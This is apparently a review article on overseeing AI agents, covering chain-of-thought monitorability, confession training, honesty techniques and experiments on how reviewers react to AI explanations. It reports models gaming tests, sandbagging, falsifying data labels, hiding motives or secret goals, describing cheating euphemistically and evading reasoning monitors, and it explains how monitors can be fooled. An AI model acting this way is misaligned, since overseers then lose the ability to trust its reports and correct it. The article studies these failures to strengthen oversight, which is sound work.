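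The researchers picked the hard cases because errors in the text affected the outcome, so finding a lasting internal effect in those cases is partly what one would expect. They also tested only one model and one concept. But Šekrst describes two other studies with consistent results. Tutek and colleagues removed the information in particular reasoning steps from a model's parameters and found that some steps affected its predictions and others did not. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues found that answers depended more on the written reasoning when the problem required more computation and when the model had been tuned for reasoning.

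### Faithful reasoning that a monitor cannot judge

In a November 2026 paper, Li and colleagues call for separate evidence of faithfulness and monitorability, and show how reasoning can have one without the other. They had DeepSeek-14B analyse 200 pieces of code for vulnerabilities. The researchers could tell from the model's activations whether its reasoning had identified a vulnerability, with AUROC scores between 0.84 and 0.98 for this and two related steps. However, a program that read only the text did about as well, so the activations may just reflect the words the model had just processed.

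They therefore removed the part of the activations associated with identifying a vulnerability. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random parts of the same kind. This is causal evidence that the stated step had some effect on the answer, though the difference is borderline at this sample size.

The monitor was the three-model jury that accepted the faulty argument about null characters. It was given the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the correct answer, and rated each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. For DeepSeek-14B, its ratings matched the human ratings 42% of the time, while rating every analysis "correct" would have matched 53%. Of the 34 incorrect analyses from three models, the jury marked only four as incorrect.

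Two human reviewers with the same material agreed with each other moderately well (Cohen's kappa 0.56), while the jury's agreement with either of them was about 0.15. The text therefore contained information that the jury failed to use, so the jury's poor result is not evidence that the reasoning was unfaithful. A company that responded by training its model to write longer explanations would be changing the model when the problem was in the jury.

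Monitoring can also succeed when nobody knows whether the reasoning is faithful. In a second study, Li and colleagues told the model that an expert endorsed an answer that was in fact wrong. A GPT-5.4 monitor then judged in 22 cases whether this had changed the model's answer, and it was right every time. But the monitor had the correct answers, and every changed answer was the one the expert had endorsed, so a simple rule that ignored the reasoning would have scored just as well.

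About 73% of the reasoning texts in the selected cases mentioned the expert. To find out how the cue worked inside the model, the researchers copied activations from a run without the cue into a run with it. They then measured how much of the model's original preference came back:

restored share = (*m* after copying − *m* with the cue) ÷ (*m* without the cue − *m* with the cue).

Here *m* is the margin by which the model favours the correct answer over the expert's. Suppose the margin is 4 without the cue, −2 with it and 1 after copying. The restored share is (1 + 2) ÷ (4 + 2), or one half. If copying at one place restored a much larger share in the swayed cases than in the others, that place would help explain the cue's effect.

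Seven such analyses failed to reliably locate the influence within the network. It may be spread across the network, or the methods may be too weak to find it. Li and colleagues conclude that a university could use the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but should not show students the model's reasoning as an account of how it reached those answers.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

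Developers now publish tests of this kind when they release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which one model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first model did. The question may be whether a planted hint affected the first model's answer, which steps it used to solve a problem, or whether it cheated. OpenAI checks the monitor's replies against labels from a separate grader.

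The score, called g-mean², is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

Monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only the model's actions and final answers, and longer reasoning generally made them more accurate. This is good evidence that the chain of thought is useful, even though hint tests show it is incomplete. But at most lengths, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning scored lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra writes less and sometimes writes no reasoning at all. On several tasks, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length.

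The gap did not close everywhere. In the "Patient opinion" set of health questions, the added information shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for them. Astra's final answers in the same test cited the added information more often than Sol's did. Young found most of the acknowledgements in the reasoning, but here the answers had become more informative and the reasoning less so. Overseers who have access to both should therefore read both.

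A euphemism can also mislead a monitor, even if the model does not intend it to. On coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol more plainly described its own as getting round a restriction. OpenAI does not regard this as proof of deliberate concealment.

OpenAI also measures controllability, a model's ability to shape its reasoning on request, for example by avoiding certain words or writing only in lower case. Reasoning that a model can shape this way is weaker evidence of how the model works. In reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the rates were 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol.

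The gap between Sol's two results shows how much the score depends on the test. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) warns that low scores on current controllability tests can make people too confident in monitoring. In some tests, OpenAI's newer models can also evade monitors that read only their reasoning, as thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### Do hard tasks force a model to reason in text?

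There is an argument for relying on the chain of thought that does not require the model to be candid. It appears in work by Emmons and colleagues (2025), who distinguish reasoning text that does part of the computation from text that merely rationalises an answer. The argument runs as follows:

1. A language model of the usual kind passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps it can perform before it writes the next token.
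2. If a task needs more successive steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back.
3. The text then contains the intermediate results that the task requires.
4. A monitor that reads and understands the text can see them.

The experiments with edited reasoning support the second step, since errors in the text were most harmful in hard cases. OpenAI tested the whole argument by having Astra solve mathematics problems on the side while it worked on a programming job. Astra needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve these problems. A monitor that had the full record and was told to look for irrelevant mathematics detected it every time.

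What counts as a hard task changes as models improve. The AI Security Institute gave models competition mathematics problems without letting them write out any reasoning. For each model, it estimated how long humans would need for problems that the model could solve 50% of the time. The estimate was 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. Some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure. Even so, many tasks that once required a model to write out its steps probably no longer do.

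A model can answer a simple recall question without writing out any steps towards the answer. In one of OpenAI's controllability examples, Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything except the question. Its reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, but it still gave the right name.

A more basic limit is that the argument covers only the reasoning a task requires. Working out the correct pay for 40 timesheets takes many steps, and the payroll agent would have to write at least some of them down. It needs hardly any steps to notice the comment "midnight shifts wrong??" and open the overtime routine. The agent could therefore write several pages of accurate and necessary calculation without mentioning the comment. The manager could check the arithmetic from those pages but would not learn why the agent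 had opened the routine.

Hint tests catch this kind of omission because choosing the option a professor recommends requires no calculation. Motives can also go unwritten because acting on them requires no calculation. Researchers at Anthropic examined a model's internals during training on coding tasks where it was especially likely to tailor its work to the grader. According to Digital Applied, which reviewed Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, about 24% of the training episodes contained signs that the model was aware of being graded, but its written reasoning almost never mentioned this.

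In that case the awareness changed how the model presented its work, for instance by adding caveats and displays of openness, but did not change the code. The rate fell to about 3% in real use. Still, readers of a handoff report rely on caveats and openness to decide how much to check. Someone who monitored only the chain of thought would have had no sign that the model had included some of them for the grader.

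The argument is stronger when acting on a motive is complicated. An agent that wanted to keep a false story consistent across ten files and several test runs would have to keep track of many details, and some of them would probably appear in its written reasoning. But a slight preference for the answer the manager seems to want requires no planning, so it may affect the agent's answer without appearing there.

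This also depends on how models are built. Šekrst summarises a warning by Korbak and colleagues that newer designs could reason through several steps without producing any text. The second step of the argument would fail for such a model.

### What asking afterwards adds

If the chain of thought leaves out the comment, the manager can still ask the agent why it looked at overtime. In asking, she assumes that the model can introspect, meaning that it can report on its own internal workings. To test this, researchers can check the model's report against measurements of the network or against a known state they have planted in it.

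Young cites work by Kadavath and colleagues showing that models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly, but this is different from being able to identify what led to the answer. Similarly, a person may be rightly confident of recognising a face without knowing which features they used.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model, and compared it with what the model wrote. Šekrst reports that in some cases the model started from an answer it was given and made up a plausible chain of reasoning to support it. The mismatch was visible only in the traced computation, and it also occurred with ordinary questions, where the model had nothing to hide. The model wrote these explanations before or along with its answers. There is little reason to expect explanations written afterward to be closer to the computation,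 because the model then also has a finished answer to justify.

A model does not always correct a false report when asked a follow-up question either. In a simulated research task from the testing group Apollo Research, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Sol did so far more often, in 36 of 100 runs. According to the system card, Astra responded to some follow-up questions by repeating the false claims or withholding corrections.

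A later explanation is still useful as a hypothesis. If the agent says it chose the routine because of how the routine splits shifts, the manager can have someone change that feature and see whether the agent still goes there first. She should avoid asking "Did the comment influence you?", because the question is itself a cue, and a model that tends to agree with its user may say yes even if the comment had no influence.

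Deleting the comment is a better test if she repeats it, because an agent may act differently on two runs of the same task. If the agent examines the overtime routine in nine of ten runs with the comment and two of ten without it, the comment clearly affects where it looks, whatever reason it gives. This test is hardly worth the trouble for a single payroll fault, but it would be sensible before the company relied on the agent to search the rest of its software.

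### Summaries and hidden reasoning

Nearly all of these experiments used raw reasoning text, but overseers often get less than that. Li and colleagues distinguish four levels of access: the activations, the raw reasoning, a version the provider has summarised or filtered, and the explanation written for the user. Their results cover only the first two, so they do not show how well a monitor would do with a summary.

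A summary also makes an omission harder to interpret. If it does not mention the comment in the payroll code, the agent may never have written about the comment, or the summariser may have dropped it as a minor detail. Only someone with the raw text can tell which happened, and the raw text is becoming harder to read. The AI Security Institute found that Astra reasons in a compressed style that can generally be followed but contains more phrases of unclear meaning than before.

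A summary's value also depends on the reader. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an evaluation by Algaba and colleagues that measured how much summaries and full reasoning help a reader predict whether an answer is correct. The benefit varied substantially with how capable the reader was and whether it could see the original prompt. So testing summaries with a strong model that sees the full prompt does not show that they will help a busy manager who sees neither the prompt nor the files.

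When the institute tested Astra in long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing. The institute had intended to use the summaries for monitoring, and warned that gaps on this scale could undermine that monitoring if they also occurred in ordinary use.

Even professional testers sometimes lack access to a model's raw reasoning. Apollo measured how often Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, and found it in 41.1% of samples at one of the higher effort settings. Sol was the obvious comparison, but Apollo had no access to Sol's chain of thought, so it used the older GPT-5.5, which showed such awareness in 27.7% of samples.

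Raw reasoning can be especially useful after something goes wrong. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and outside researchers investigated. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led the inquiry, said it would have been greatly hindered without the transcripts of the agents' reasoning. A provider that shows its customers only summaries could still store the raw text and release it to investigators. The payroll manager would not normally see it, but someone could consult it if the agent's account of its work were disputed.

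## Training models to report their own faults

An overseer who reads a model's reasoning, or questions the model afterwards, depends on what it discloses. Developers can train a model to disclose more. Ordinary reinforcement learning can discourage disclosure because it scores the finished work. A payroll agent that reports that 28 of 40 timesheets failed to load may score lower than one that falsely claims to have run all 40, especially if the grader doesn't check the log.

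### How a confession works

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that removes this penalty. The company trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model to write a confession after its main answer:

1. The model answers the request, and the usual graders score the answer for correctness, helpfulness, style, safety and so on.
2. A system message, which comes from the developer and not the user, asks for a confession about that answer.
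3. The model lists every instruction and goal the answer should have met, including unstated ones. It judges whether the answer met each of them, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
4. A separate model scores the confession on whether the list is complete, the judgements are accurate and the uncertainties are all there.
5. That score trains only the confession. It never raises or lowers the reward for the main answer.

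Suppose the payroll agent gets full marks for a report that conceals the failed timesheets. If it then admits the concealment in its confession, it earns a further reward and keeps the original one. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in, collect the reward and keep what it gained by misbehaving.

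Because the confession and the main answer are rewarded separately, this training puts no new pressure on the model to be honest in its main answer, which includes the handoff report. The finance manager therefore benefits only if somebody requests the confession and shows it to her.

### Results by type of fault

OpenAI tested the model on tasks that differed from its training and were meant to provoke faults. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that in 11 of 12 evaluations, the model confessed at least half the time when it had misbehaved. In hacking tests, where a model can score well through a trick instead of doing the task, the confession rate was sometimes nearly 90%, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest* (2025).

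| Fault | How often the model confessed to it |
|---|---|
| Inventing facts (five evaluations) | About 93% |
| Hacking (some of the tests) | Nearly 90% |
| Ignoring required word counts | Near 100% by the end of training |
| Underperforming on purpose | No single rate published, and full confessions became rarer in a later training run |

In one underperformance test that VentureBeat describes, a score above 50% would supposedly erase the model's knowledge. The model deliberately got half the questions wrong and hid this in its answer, but then confessed, "The user wanted correct answers, but we sabotaged half of them."

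After the later training run, Barak and colleagues read the confessions that had counted as misses on such a test. In most, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it was trying to stay below the threshold. An overseer reading such a confession would know to redo the work, but would not learn that the model had been acting on a motive of its own.

They also compared confessions before and after training. Training made little difference when the model had done nothing wrong. When it had misbehaved, confessions from before training often discussed the fault but expressed uncertainty about whether it had happened, while those from after training more often listed it as a failure.

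### What the 4.4% counts

OpenAI reports that, averaged across its evaluations, the model did not comply and then did not confess in 4.4% of cases, which it calls "false negatives". This figure is a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong, whereas a false-negative rate usually means the share of faults that a check misses.

The difference matters to a reviewer who sees no confession. Suppose a model completes 1,000 tasks, makes a fault in 100 of them and never confesses falsely:

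| | 4.4% of all tasks | 4.4% of tasks with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Faults without a confession | 44 | About 4 |
| Share of faults missed | 44% | 4.4% |
| Tasks without a confession | 944 | About 904 |
| Chance that a task without a confession has a fault | 4.7% | 0.5% |

In this example, a reviewer who mistook the 4.4% for a share of faults would find a missing confession almost ten times as reassuring as they should.

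The model probably failed to confess far fewer than 44% of its faults in OpenAI's tests, because the tests were built to provoke faults. If half of the cases contained a fault, unconfessed faults in 4.4% of all cases would amount to 8.8% of faults. In the five evaluations for invented facts, the model invented something and confessed in 39.2% of cases, and invented something without confessing in 2.9%, so it failed to confess in about 7% of the cases where it invented something (2.9 ÷ 42.1).

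In another 42.2% of cases, the model neither invented a fact nor confessed to inventing one. So a reviewer who saw no confession would face a 6% chance of an invented fact (2.9 ÷ 45.1). But the published outcomes add up to only 95.3%. If the missing cases were all unconfessed inventions, the chance would be about 15%.

The remaining 11% of cases were false confessions. About one in five confessions in these tests was mistaken (11 ÷ 50.2), so someone would have to check the confessions.

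None of these rates applies directly to a payroll office. The manager would need to know how often the agent makes mistakes in payroll work and what share of them it confesses.

### When telling the truth is easier

Barak and colleagues argue that training should favour truthful confessions even if the model can fool the confession grader. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a difficult programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the task grader, so training favours the trick. Denying the trick might also fool the confession grader half the time. But the model can easily show how it cheated, and the confession grader can easily check this. If the confession grader accepts such an admission more than half the time, admitting the trick earns more reward on average than denying it.

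This approach makes honesty the best strategy only if the grader is more likely to accept a true admission than a false denial, whereas the Brier penalty for stated confidence always does.

OpenAI tested the argument by using a weak model to grade both answers and confessions. In one task, the user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whatever its real length, and the grader, which was bad at counting, increasingly accepted these labels as accurate. By the end of training, however, the model's confessions reported nearly every failure to meet the word counts.

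This is good evidence that confessions can become honest under a grader that models can fool, but the fault was unusually easy to verify. Once a confession points to a sentence with the wrong length, even a weak grader can count the words. It is harder to check whether a payroll agent noticed a comment in the code or believed a test was adequate. If a grader accepted 90% of confident denials and only 80% of awkward admissions, training would reward denial more often than admission.

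Automatic graders make mistakes about self-reports. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), a language model judged whether other models had correctly described their hidden behaviours. A majority of human raters agreed with only 64% of the reports it accepted. Giving the grader the trajectory would help, but FaithDetector had the trajectory and still missed some unfaithful claims.

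The argument also assumes that the model knows what it did wrong. OpenAI found that nearly all of the missed confessions came from unclear instructions or from mistakes the model had not noticed. For example, the coding agent that uploaded its work to the wrong copy of a project and wrote "Done" had no sign that anything was wrong, so an honest confession would not have listed the upload as a failure. The confession could still have mentioned, under uncertainties, that the agent had not opened the pull request.

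A small reproduction suggests that models would report their faults more accurately if they checked their work again. Abhishu repeated the word-count experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, and its confessions became more honest with training. In separate tests on models without confession training, most of the false confessions disappeared when the prompt made the model number every word first. But when given an instruction designed to override its honesty, the trained model confessed only about 3% of its failures. This evidence is weak, and it comes from a post that the LessWrong forum's moderators rejected. Abhishu also scored confessions against the actual word counts, so the experiment does not show what happens when the grader can be fooled.

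### What a confession leaves out

A confession covers only whether the model followed its instructions. The payroll agent broke no instruction when the comment "midnight shifts wrong??" led it to the overtime routine, so it could confess honestly without mentioning the comment.

In tests that included hints and biases, Barak and colleagues found that a monitor given confessions often did worse than one that read the chain of thought, though in some cases confessions improved its score. They regard the two as complementary. The chain of thought may contain something nobody thought to ask about. Confessions worked even when the model had answered without writing any reasoning, so they could become more useful if newer models write down less of their reasoning.

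### Practising on factual errors

Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried a simpler method, self-report fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of the desired responses. They wrote 385 school-level questions and made two examples from each, one with a correct answer and one with a false answer. In each example, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies truthfully. They trained GPT-4.1 on all 770 examples, including the false answers, so that it would learn to admit errors it had actually made.

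They then gave the model long tasks with a secret goal. In one, it had to book travel for a group of visitors while choosing only American Airlines flights, which cost far more. The researchers told it to keep the goal confidential and afterwards asked it whether it had hidden goals.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for detecting a hidden goal | 0 | 0.98 |
| Details of the goal revealed | 0% | 28% to 100%, depending on the task |

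The original model denied having a secret goal every time. After training on ordinary factual errors, the model nearly always admitted to having a secret goal, and it falsely reported one in at most 1% of cases. It still admitted to the goal when the researchers supplied an innocent cover story. Questions about whether it was causing harm worked less well, partly because booking expensive flights is not obviously harmful.

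The transfer from school questions to secret goals is striking, but these goals were written in the model's instructions. Repeating an instruction may be easier for a model than describing a tendency it acquired in training. An admission also counted as correct whether or not the model had achieved the goal, which it did in 45% to 100% of attempts. The answers therefore revealed the model's instructions, but an overseer would still need the trajectory to find out what the model did.

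Other models are more prone to false confessions. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct about four traits that nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations. It claimed them in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, while two Qwen models did so in 2.5% or fewer. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a control model that confessed, in specific and alarming terms, to goals nobody had trained into it. The wording of the question largely determined the details of the confession. A confession therefore needs supporting evidence as much as a denial does.

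### Anthropic's comparison of honesty techniques

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on Claude models that lied in five settings. In one, a model gave wrong answers when the user seemed to intend harm. In another, the researchers had trained a model to follow encrypted instructions and deny knowing about them.

| Method | Average honesty across the five settings |
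|---|---|
| No intervention | 27% |
| Training on honest answers to prompts that encourage deception | 52% |
| The same training, with a prompt that asks for honesty | 65% |

With training and prompting combined, honesty was near or above 80% in three of the settings. Honesty was lowest for a model that had learned to conceal a goal, at 36% with training alone and 10% with prompting alone. That setting is the closest to an overseer asking a model about its motives.

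Wang and colleagues also tried to train an honest mode, marked by special tags, without changing the model's ordinary behaviour. This did no better than general honesty training. The model still sometimes lied in the honest mode, and the training also made its ordinary answers more honest. These results count against assuming that a model will never lie in a confession, although the training differed from OpenAI's.

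*Split Personality Training* (2026) separates honest reporting from the main work more strictly. It trains the honest reporter as a set of added weights that stays off during the main work, so the training cannot change how the model does that work.

### What the papers leave unshown

Sam Marks, a co-author of the Anthropic comparison, has questioned how much these papers show about honesty. He thinks self-report training improves honesty only if it includes situations where the model would otherwise have lied. He reports that Li's method had almost no effect when the model was trained to produce only the honest follow-ups and not the false first answers. GPT-4.1 admitted its factual errors every time even before this training, so training on the follow-ups had no dishonesty to correct.

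Marks has a similar doubt about OpenAI's experiments. The tests gave the model an incentive to misbehave but no clear incentive to lie about it afterwards, and even the untrained model confessed fairly well. He suspects that training made the confessions more thorough rather than more honest. OpenAI's researchers then checked the untrained model's missed confessions and found no deliberate omissions either, which supports his reading. They still think honesty may have improved as well.

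A more thorough confession helps a reviewer even if the model has only learned to check its work more carefully, but such a model may still conceal a fault when it has a reason to. Marks proposes testing confessions in cases where the model would lie in its confession without the training, and comparing the special confession request with an ordinary follow-up question.

Choosing models for such tests is difficult. Cooney and colleagues show that many models trained to lie may not believe their statements are false, so it is unclear whether they are lying. Marks and Nanda (2026) instead use Chinese models trained to censor political topics. These models often state falsehoods about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they know the truth.

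### When a model sides with its grader

A confession grader rewards honesty, but a model could learn to earn that reward without becoming honest in general. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training.

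For each version, they trained two copies on invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced coding tasks that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest with a supervisor.

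| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it thought the grader wanted. The researchers found a similar trend in neutral coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. They studied only coding tasks, and safety training might reduce the effect, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

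The 9% figure is encouraging for confessions. A model that follows its grader will mostly be honest where it expects honesty to be rewarded, and a request for a confession makes clear that it will be. But the model may then be honest only in its confessions. Its handoff report is still part of the main answer, where a grader may reward work that only looks finished.

Such a model would also do well in tests of confessions, because a model that is optimising for an honesty grader's approval gives the same answers as an honest model as long as the grader can recognise the truth. Their answers may differ when the grader is easy to fool, or when the model concludes that nobody is scoring the confession. Either kind of model could have produced OpenAI's 4.4%. Højmark's method could distinguish them by teaching two copies of a confession-trained model opposite beliefs about what the confession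 grader rewards. If the number of admitted faults differed sharply between the copies, the model's honesty would depend on the grader.

ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* warns that confessions could lose their value if developers used them to train away the faults they reveal. The model would then have an incentive to hide those faults, because admitting one would lead to training against it.

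### Later work and use in released models

Asking for a structured self-report without special training may add little. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) tested a record that the model wrote in the same pass as its answer. The record mirrored the answer, so it would not give an overseer an independent check. The paper also cites Guo and colleagues, who found that a task-specific instruction to report problems reduced deceptive reporting when tools failed. An overseer can add such an instruction even to a closed model.

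Training can also target the main report. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) found that a model's tendency to disclose failure was unstable under reinforcement learning. In a 7-billion-parameter model, adding a training method that anchors the model's behaviour on failed tasks reduced false claims of success by 12.7 percentage points and cases where the model ended without mentioning the failure by 19.1 points. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method had no detectable effect on the average rate of either.

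Confessions were not a ChatGPT feature when OpenAI announced them, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is teaching AI models to 'confess' when they hallucinate* pointed out. In January 2026, Barak and colleagues still only hoped to try large-scale training, with confessions included in all the tasks OpenAI uses to train its production models. This is possible because the grader does not need to know in advance whether the model complied. General honesty training is further along, and Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their best-performing method resembled practices Anthropic already used.

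## What reports and explanations do to reviewers' decisions: experiments with people

Suppose the payroll agent reports that 28 of the 40 timesheets failed to load. This helps only if the finance manager notices it and withholds her approval. Experiments with people test whether reviewers respond to such information. Researchers show participants answers known to be right or wrong, vary what appears alongside each answer, and record which answers participants accept.

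### The standard design

In these experiments, some participants work alone, some see an AI system's answer, and others also see a confidence figure or an explanation. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a large early version with about 100 people in each condition. Participants either judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or answered 20 logic questions from law school entrance exams.

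The AI system judged 84% of the reviews correctly, about as well as people did alone, so the two together could potentially do better than either. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, and people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Another group also saw highlighted words that supported the AI's answer, and they were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the AI's answer and confidence alone on any of the three tasks.

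On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects can offset each other in an overall score, so researchers count the two cases separately.

An invented example shows why. A reviewer receives 100 findings, of which 50 are wrong, first without explanations and then with persuasive ones:

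| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Finding is right (50) | 35 without explanations, 42 with them | 15 without, 8 with |
| Finding is wrong (50) | 20 without, 35 with | 30 without, 15 with |

With explanations, the reviewer accepts 77 findings instead of 55 and would probably report more trust in the agent. But correct decisions fall from 65 (35 + 30) to 57 (42 + 15).

The result also depends on how often the agent is right. If *p* is the share of findings that are right, *a* the share of right findings the reviewer accepts and *b* the share of wrong ones, then

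correct decisions = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*).

In the example, *a* rises from 0.70 to 0.84 and *b* from 0.40 to 0.70. If 90 of the 100 findings were right, the same explanations would raise the number of correct decisions from 69 to about 79, because accepting a finding would usually be the right choice. But the reviewer would also accept seven of the ten wrong findings instead of four. Where a wrong approval could do serious harm, the total number of correct decisions would be the wrong measure to use.

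Some experiments cover only half of this table. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), 34 participants followed the AI's recommendation most often when it came with moderate explanations. The experiment did not vary whether the recommendation was correct, so it cannot show whether following it more often improved their decisions.

### Explanations and reasoning text

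In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people yes-or-no questions along with a language model's answers. Explanations raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, which is why participants so often agreed with wrong answers even without an explanation.

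A few of the explanations contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. An explanation can therefore help readers notice an error if it includes a fact they can check against the conclusion.

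In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation. They gave high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were meant to be hard enough that participants couldn't check the answers themselves. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged four right and four wrong answers from DeepSeek R1.

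| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that the answer was correct | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought persuade people whether or not the answer is right. But in their own data, people accepted wrong answers as often with the chain of thought as without it. The results for the one-sided argument fit the conclusion better, because it raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, though the increase was much larger for right ones.

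Only the arguments for and against and, to a lesser extent, the summary lowered acceptance of wrong answers. With about 100 wrong answers per group, a gap of seven points could easily be chance. Arguments for and against deserve a larger trial because an agent can write them easily. Bansal and colleagues tried something similar by highlighting evidence against the AI's answer whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with doubtful answers less often, but after rejecting one they still had to work out the right answer, and their decisions were not significantly more accurate.

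Participants were poor judges of how useful an explanation was. In 83.0% of cases, they rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how DeepSeek R1 had reached its answer, a higher share than for any other kind of explanation. But a different model had written the argument afterwards, so it had no connection with R1's reasoning. When participants found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% of them correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. A company that chose its report format by asking users what they found helpful could therefore end up with the most persuasive format.

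People with programming experience can also misjudge AI output. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested how well 86 Python programmers judged assertions written by LLMs. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it is not. Some researchers have proposed that developers review assertions instead of the whole program. The participants correctly judged 74% of the right assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

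One wrong assertion tested a function that returns the items two lists have in common, without duplicates. The assertion required any shared item that appeared twice in the first list to appear twice in the result, so it failed on the correct answer. The mistake is easy to miss because the assertion reads much like the function's description, and developers in a follow-up study often worked by comparing the two.

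Comments explaining the assertions gave no overall benefit. Inaccurate or incomplete comments led to worse judgements than accurate comments did (odds ratio 0.58), and made programmers more confident than having no comment did (4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99).

### Omissions are the hardest to notice

In earlier sections, the most awkward problems in agents' reports were omissions, such as failing to mention repeated training runs or a comment that led the agent to a fault. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured how often readers notice omissions. They showed 800 people one case each, with a picture and a short text about a moral situation, an AI's verdict and its chain of thought. The researchers had planted an error in the reasoning in most cases, and they asked each person whether the reasoning contained one.

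| Reasoning | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| Missing step or premise | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

Some participants may have been paying attention but thought a missing premise too obvious to need stating. But most missed the omission even though the question had told them to look for an error, which the manager reading the payroll report is not told to do.

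People who missed a planted error trusted the system almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning (3.12 and 3.23 on a seven-point scale), while those who noticed one rated their trust at 1.99. Readers' agreement with the verdict may have affected how carefully they read, but the experiment cannot show which came first.

Six AI models given the same task also had the most trouble detecting omissions. In one test, their detection rate rose from 31% to 79% when the prompt listed the kinds of error to look for, and false alarms did not increase. A list of required fields in a report could help human readers in the same way, by letting them check whether anything is missing, but Park and colleagues did not test this.

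### How readers respond to stated doubt

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim et al., 2024) provides the clearest evidence that an AI's expressions of doubt can improve people's decisions. In the experiment, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. The AI system answered half of the questions wrongly. For some participants, half of its answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for others with an impersonal one such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

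| What people had | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 1.57 |
| AI without doubts | 88.5% | 33.0% | 2.13 |
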